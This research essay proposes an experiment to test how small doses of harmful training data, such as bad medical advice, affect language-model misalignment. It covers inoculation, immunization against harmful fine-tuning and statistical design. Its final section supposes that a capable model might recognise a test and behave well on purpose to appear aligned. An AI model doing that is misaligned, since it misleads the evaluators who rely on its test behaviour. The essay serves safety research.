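The amount of midtraining text also mattered. The team trained nine models on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of the special documents. The smallest dose did little. Misalignment on advice questions was lowest at 300 million tokens (26%) and rose to 38% at 1.8 billion. On the broader tests, it rose from 19% to 26% between the same two doses. The team suspects that models learn the described misbehaviour more readily than the condition attached to it, so very large doses may begin to teach the misbehaviour.

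This looks like part of a hormetic curve, but the largest dose still did better than no dose. The team trained one model per dose. A separate model with the same 300-million-token dose scored 21% on advice questions instead of 26%. That difference gives some idea of the noise, and the rise to 38% looks real by comparison. But in reinforcement learning, the second 300-million-token model was far less well protected than the first, so the same recipe and dose can evidently produce very different models.

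### False claims paired with corrections

Raza and colleagues recommend a dose of 5–10% for their method, "model immunization", and support that range with a test of several doses in one model, Mistral-7B.

| Share of labelled false claims | New false claims rejected | TruthfulQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
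| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Rejection rises steeply and then levels off, while general ability declines slowly, which explains the recommended range. The first row is again the model before any fine-tuning, not a zero-dose control, so the 17-point jump from 0% to 2% may overstate the effect of the false claims.

With 1,611 false claims and 30,609 truthful pairs, a 20% share requires either repeating each false claim almost five times or dropping about four-fifths of the truthful pairs, so changing the share may also have changed the amount of repetition or truthful data. All 200 claims in the rejection test were false, so a model that rejected every statement would score 100%. Raza and colleagues warn that a heavily immunized model might refuse to discuss vaccines even for legitimate purposes.

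Protection carried over only partly to new subjects. A model trained only on false health claims rejected 84.2% of new health falsehoods, 68.5% of scientific ones and 61.8% of political ones.

It is also doubtful that these examples count as harmful data, because they teach the model to meet a false claim with a correction, which is what the developer wants. They are more like the unsafe drafts with critiques that Lu and colleagues used in late pretraining than like bad answers left in a training set.

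### Comparing the methods

The steering vector and the inoculation adapter, like an inoculation prompt, are present while the model trains on the harmful data, whereas a vaccine is given before exposure.

| Method | What the model is exposed to | How the exposure is marked or separated | Doses tested | Later harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | A trait vector, usually alongside harmful data | The developer removes the vector | Strengths from 0 to 3, one run each | None |
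| Inoculation adapters | An adapter that carries the trait, alongside harmful data | The developer removes the adapter | With or without the adapter | None |
| Inoculation midtraining | Documents about unsafe AI | A new token and an explanation | None, and nine amounts from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens | Risky advice, always with the token |
| Model immunization | False claims | A label and a correction | 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, in one model | None |

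Inoculation midtraining comes closest to a challenge test, since models given different earlier doses all received the same harmful training later. But every example in that later training included the token, so the midtrained models could associate the bad advice with it. The team acknowledges that adding the token assumes a developer knows roughly where the bad data are. To show vaccine-like resistance, the midtrained models would have to stay aligned after training on risky advice without the token.

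## The experiment that would settle the question

No experiment so far combines several low doses of harmful data, a matched zero-dose control, and a challenge, meaning later harmful training without a marker. One that did could separate the main hypotheses if it gave every model the challenge and tested each one on ordinary prompts, on cued prompts (which resemble the harmful examples), and after the challenge.

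### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares misalignment rates with those of the zero-dose control on the same test. The hypotheses therefore agree at zero dose by definition, and an error in measuring the control distorts every other comparison.

| Hypothesis | Low dose, ordinary prompts | Low dose, cued prompts | Low dose, after a challenge | High dose, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
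| Threshold | Same | Same | Same | Higher |
| Linear no-threshold | Higher, in proportion to dose | Higher, in proportion to dose | Slightly higher | Much higher |
| Priming | Same or higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Hormesis | Lower | No prediction | No prediction | Higher |
| Vaccination | No prediction | No prediction | Lower | No prediction |

For the priming hypothesis to be right, only one of its predictions for cued prompts and challenges has to hold. More than one hypothesis can also be true. In the mixtures that Dubiński and colleagues tested, GPT-4o seemed to show a threshold on ordinary prompts and priming on cued ones. A dose could also protect against later training while making current behaviour slightly worse.

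Testing only on ordinary prompts can't distinguish the threshold, priming and vaccination hypotheses, because under all three a low dose can give the same results as no dose. The threshold and linear hypotheses are also hard to tell apart at low doses. If the misalignment rate rises in a straight line from 10% at zero dose to 60% at full dose, it is 10.5% at a 1% dose. Distinguishing that from 10% takes about 58,000 independent answers from each arm (each group of models given the same treatment).

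### Designs that leave the question open

Many studies compare training on harmful data alone with training on harmless data alone. All the disputed dose-response curves pass through those two points, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

Kaplan came closest to a good dose-response design. It included both a zero-dose control and the untouched model, and each larger dose contained all the bad answers from the smaller ones. But most doses had only one training run, and the experiment included no cued prompts or later harmful training. With reasoning on, the compared models also ran on different servers. Readings of one unchanged model varied by up to 3 points between servers, more than any effect measured at a low dose.

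Existing challenge tests have the opposite weakness, because they cover too few doses. *Alignment Pretraining* tested one model of each kind, and Rao and colleagues trained a model twice on the same risky advice without varying the amount. In *Deep Ignorance*, models pretrained without text on biological threats resisted later training on that subject better than the alternatives in all but one case. However, this shows resistance to acquiring knowledge rather than resistance to misalignment.

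### The floor problem

If the zero-dose control gives no misaligned answers, the experiment can detect only harm, because a protective dose and a useless one would both leave the rate at 0%.

The problem remains if the control scores slightly above 0%. With reasoning on, Kaplan's control fell short of the aligned answer on 3.4% of questions about self-interest. A dose that halved this rate would have changed the score by 1.7 points, but the test could reliably detect only changes of about 3 points. With reasoning off, the control fell short 12.2% of the time, which left more room for improvement. But the answers also varied more, so the smallest detectable change was 8 points, and halving the rate would have changed the score by only 6.1.

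One remedy is to ask harder questions, on which the control often goes wrong. Another is to use a measure that has no floor, such as the log-probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) calculates how fine-tuning changes this measure for fixed pairs of answers. Suppose the misaligned answer is 1,000 times less probable than the aligned one in the control and 2,000 times less probable in an exposed model. The measure is then lower in the exposed model by ln 2, or 0.69, a difference that a sample of 800 answers would probably not reveal.

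In three models trained on bad advice, this measure rose by 0.29 to 0.47 on average. The experiment didn't test whether the measure falls in a model that has become better aligned. The fixed answers came from one of the three models, so a team should confirm any shift with answers that its own models write.

A challenge test solves the problem more directly, because if later harmful training raises the control's misalignment rate to 30%, a protected model has plenty of room to show a lower rate.

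### How to run a challenge test

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) describes an early version for language models. The researchers train a protected model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers and track how harmful its own answers become. The model must also remain good at harmless tasks, since otherwise a model too damaged to learn anything would count as immune.

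Biologists who run similar tests with radiation have got conflicting results, which is a reason not to rely on a single set-up. *Dose and Radioadaptive Response Analysis of Micronucleus Induction in Mouse Bone Marrow* reports giving mice priming doses of 20 to 100 milligrays before a challenge dose of 2 grays, while control mice received only the challenge. No priming schedule significantly changed the amount of chromosome damage in the strain C57BL/6. Yet *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* reports tests of three strains in which only C57BL/6 showed a protective response. The result evidently depends on details such as the outcome measured and the timing of the doses.

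Protection in AI models can be just as specific. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods for making models resist harmful training, mostly on image models. They changed one part of the attack at a time: the harmful data, the training method or the starting weights. Each kind of change substantially weakened the protection, and the model often relearned the harmful ability almost as well as an unprotected one.

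A good challenge test would therefore make four copies of each model and give each copy different further training:

- bad medical advice on new questions, using a low-rank adapter
- risky financial advice, using an adapter
- the same medical advice, but updating all the weights
- a harmless new task, to check that the model can still learn.

None of the harmful examples should carry a label or special token. Good and bad answers should also have similar lengths, because differences in length produced the false resistance that Rao and colleagues later corrected.

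The challenge must not be too strong, or every model will end up equally bad. A pilot can find the number of steps that brings the control to about 30%. Tests at several earlier steps can show whether exposed models deteriorate faster or more slowly than the control.

Different starting points complicate the comparison. Suppose the control goes from 2% to 34% misaligned and the exposed model from 5% to 35%. The exposed model ends up slightly worse but has deteriorated by 30 points instead of 32. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) addresses a similar problem in measuring whether a model relearns forgotten facts faster than it learns new ones. The analysis compares cases with matched starting levels and uses different question wordings to measure the starting level and the gain. If both came from the same questions, a starting score that was too high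 by chance would make the later rise look smaller, which could be mistaken for protection.

### The full design

A model with a billion weights is small enough to pretrain many times, and Paulo and colleagues misaligned a Llama model of that size with bad advice. Bad medical advice would be a suitable kind of harmful data, because it caused significant misalignment in all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. Insecure code would be a poor choice, because it did so in only 28% of their combinations of model and seed.

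1. **Pretraining, with early exposure.** Each model trains on 20 billion tokens, of which 30% are questions with answers. In the early arms, bad answers replace good ones until they make up 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% or 30% of all the text.
2. **Post-training.** Every model gets the same instruction and preference training.
3. **Fine-tuning, with late exposure.** Every model trains on the same 6,000 medical questions. In the late arms, 6, 18, 60, 180, 600, 1,800 or all 6,000 of the answers are bad, which gives doses from 0.1% to 100%.
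4. **First test.** Each model answers ordinary and cued prompts.
5. **Challenge.** Four copies of each model get the further training described above.
6. **Second test.** The copies answer the same kinds of prompt again.

The zero-dose control goes through every stage with only good answers. Each dose is about three times the one before, so at least two doses fall within any tenfold range. Doses of 20%, 40% and 60% would miss the disputed region. Comparing early and late arms requires reporting both the number and the share of bad examples.

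At the five lowest doses, additional arms, both early and late, get the same bad answers with a note marking each one as wrong. A model can tie part of what it learns to any fixed sentence, so to control for this, one more arm at each stage gets good answers with a neutral note on 10% of them.

The questions that get bad answers share a harmless feature, such as a ticket number at the top, so that cued prompts can include it. Some of the control's questions also have ticket numbers, but all of the control's answers are good. If the control had no ticket numbers, an effect of the ticket number itself could be mistaken for conditional misalignment.

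Comparing the fine-tuned models with the same model tested straight after post-training shows what harmless fine-tuning does on its own. In Kaplan's Llama model, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice alone. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment in GPT-4o after five to ten training steps on harmless answers written by people. A developer needs this comparison to decide whether to fine-tune at all.

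The choice of harmless data can change the effect of the harmful data. Clarke and colleagues showed this with a small image classifier trained on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The classifier misread 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%, while adding as many correctly labelled examples of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%. The experiment should therefore repeat the late arms with ordinary chat in place of the good medical answers.

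The team should name its main outcomes in advance, for instance the rate on cued prompts at the first test and the rate on ordinary prompts after the financial challenge. A pilot can guide the choice, but the main experiment then needs new questions. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour barely changed after harmful training, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. On newly written questions, it fell by 12 points. The team should also fix the score below which an answer counts as misaligned, because moving that cut-off in Bakman and colleagues' experiments changed the absolute rates, although not the overall pattern.

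### How many answers and how many models

Let *p*₁ be the misalignment rate in one arm and *p*₂ the rate in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent answers per arm. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, this is 7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this calculation and can also simulate cases where the answers are not independent.

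They usually aren't. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between answers to paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance by up to three, which would raise 4,700 to about 14,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a standard error that was a third of its correct size on a reading test with several questions per passage, equivalent to overstating the sample size ninefold. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and much of that variation cancels out. In one of Miller's examples, collecting six answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by more than half, but further repeats can't bring the reduction above two-thirds, so after a few repeats it helps more to add new questions.

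Variation between training runs is a bigger obstacle, and researchers who study animals have long faced an equivalent one. If they give a chemical to a pregnant rat and examine ten pups, they have treated one animal. *Controlling litter effects to enhance rigor and reproducibility with rodent models* defines the experimental unit as the smallest unit that researchers can randomly assign to a treatment, here the mother. *Improving basic and translational science by accounting for litter-to-litter variation* compares counting each pup separately to measuring blood pressure in both arms of ten people and claiming twenty independent readings. The mistake is common. In *Systematic review of potential developmental and reproductive toxicity of microplastics*, three of six studies of offspring made it, and nothing indicates that the other three avoided it.

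In a fine-tuning experiment, the trained model corresponds to the mother and its answers to the pups. Suppose the true misalignment rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A team trains one model at zero dose and one at a low dose, and collects 4,700 answers from each. Even if the dose has no effect and the rate averages 1% across seeds at both doses, a test that treats the answers as independent has almost a 60% chance of giving a significant difference.

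With *k* models per arm, *m* answers per model and a standard deviation *σ* between seeds, the variance of the difference between two arms is

2*σ*²/*k* + [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*km*).

More answers shrink only the second term. The table shows what it takes to detect the same fall from 1% to 0.5%.

| Models per arm | Answers per model | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | No number is enough | – |
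| 16 | about 15,000 | about 240,000 |
| 20 | 1,100 | 22,000 |
| 25 | 500 | 12,600 |
| 40 | 190 | 7,700 |

The challenge test needs fewer answers because its rates are further from zero. Suppose the control reaches 30% and a protective dose lowers this to 24%. If all the answers were independent, about 860 per arm would be enough. If rates vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points and each model answers 44 questions ten times, the experiment needs about 14 models per arm. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 per condition, so 14 is realistic.

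Fifteen models per dose and 45 zero-dose controls would be a sensible choice. The control group needs more models because every dose is compared with it. With these numbers, the experiment could detect a 6-point benefit after correcting for tests of five low doses. The pilot has to check the assumed variation between seeds, because the experiment would need roughly four times as many models if the variation were twice as large.

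### Testing for a U shape

Hormesis predicts that the misalignment rate falls and then rises as the dose increases. Researchers often test for this pattern by fitting a quadratic curve, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², and checking whether *c* differs significantly from zero. But a quadratic can only be a parabola or a straight line, so the fitted curve may bend where the data don't.

Suppose the eight late doses are numbered from 0 to 7, and the true misalignment rate is 10% at every dose up to 3%, then 12% at a 10% dose, 25% at 30% and 50% at 100%. This is close to a pure threshold curve, with no benefit at any dose. Yet the best-fitting parabola starts at 14%, falls to 5.5% at the 0.3% dose and then climbs, so a researcher who relied on it would report hormesis.

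*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) showed that under realistic conditions a quadratic test can find a U shape every time in data that have none, and that it can miss a real one no matter how large the sample is. *With or Without U?* proposes a stricter test, but Simonsohn argues that such tests are valid only if the true curve is quadratic.

Simonsohn's alternative fits one straight line to the low doses and another to the high doses. The data support a U shape only if the first line slopes significantly downwards and the second significantly upwards. In the threshold example the first line would be flat, so the test would correctly find no U.

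Choosing where to divide the doses is difficult. The R function *twolines* first fits a smooth curve and finds its lowest point. It then moves the dividing point to shift statistical power from the stronger line to the weaker one, a procedure Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood". The test must allow a gap between the lines where the doses are divided, because forcing them to meet can create a false U. It must also use standard errors that allow the noise to differ between doses. Without them, one example produced false positives about 20% of the time.

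Each trained model should contribute one point to this analysis. The test works best when several doses lie on the falling side of the curve. It could miss a dip at a single dose, and the team would then have to repeat the experiment with more doses around it. Even if one outcome showed a significant U shape, a claim of hormesis would still have to pass the other checks, including the one for harm elsewhere.

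### Results that would refute each hypothesis

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A low dose raises the misalignment rate above the control's, which rules out a threshold at or above that dose |
| Linear no-threshold | The rate at a middle dose lies clearly above or below the straight line between the control and the full dose |
| Priming | Low-dose models match the control on cued prompts and after every harmful challenge |
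| Hormesis | No low dose does better than the control on a test with room for improvement |
| Vaccination | Low-dose models become misaligned as easily as the control in every harmful challenge |

Three of these results depend on finding no difference, and a non-significant result isn't enough to show that. The team must state in advance the largest difference it would ignore, then show that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. Kaplan used a margin of 5 percentage points but chose it after seeing the data. With 15 exposed models and 45 controls, the design has about an 84% chance of meeting that standard after a challenge if the dose has no effect. The design could still miss a protective effect of 2 points.

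The threshold model is the hardest to refute because its defenders can always place the threshold below the lowest dose tested. The straight-line model can be tested at doses of 10% and 30%, where it predicts rates of 15% and 25% in the earlier example. At a 0.1% dose it predicts 10.05%, and confirming that would take more than five million answers per arm. The experiment can show whether a low dose has an effect large enough to matter to a developer, but it can't prove that the effect is exactly zero.

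### Cost at small scale

Pretraining accounts for most of the cost. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 83 hours, which costs $250 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The 12 early arms and the control need 225 such runs, or about $56,000. The late arms can start from the control's pretrained models, so they add no pretraining cost.

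Fine-tuning is much cheaper. The full design has 420 models, each with one round of fine-tuning and four more for the challenge. If each round takes half an hour of GPU time, including generating and judging the answers, all the rounds together would cost about $3,200. The whole experiment would cost roughly $60,000, plus staff time and the generation of several billion tokens of matched good and bad answers.

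A team interested only in fine-tuning could start from an existing open model and run the late arms and control for about $1,800. That would answer the question facing the developer with 200 bad answers, at least for one model and one kind of bad advice.

### What would not transfer to frontier models

Larger models may respond more strongly to harmful data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the correlation between a model's size and the misalignment it acquired was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for bad medical advice. A dose that has no effect on a one-billion-parameter model could therefore harm a model hundreds of times larger. The data's potency also differs between models, so a developer couldn't predict the larger model's response by multiplying the small model's dose-response curve by a constant.

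The training method matters too. Clarke and colleagues' model learned to answer in German both when they trained adapters and when they updated all its weights, but in most of the full-weight runs it lost the habit in later passes through the data. When they trained adapters with a simpler optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), the model never learned the habit. Frontier developers also use far more reinforcement learning than this design includes, and their models reason before they answer. Nobody knows whether reasoning hides damage in those models as completely as it did in Kaplan's much smaller one.

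Frontier models may also recognise the test. Two judge models gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. The questions about self-interest that looked most like tests showed no less damage than the others, so recognition probably did not distort that experiment. But a more capable model might behave well on purpose during both the first test and the challenge, and its low misalignment rate would then be weak evidence of how it treats real users.

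A developer with access to larger models could repeat the late arms at three or four sizes. If a 1% dose had the same effect at every size, the small-scale result would be a reasonable guide. If it protected the smallest model and primed the largest, the developer would have to rely on tests of its own frontier model.
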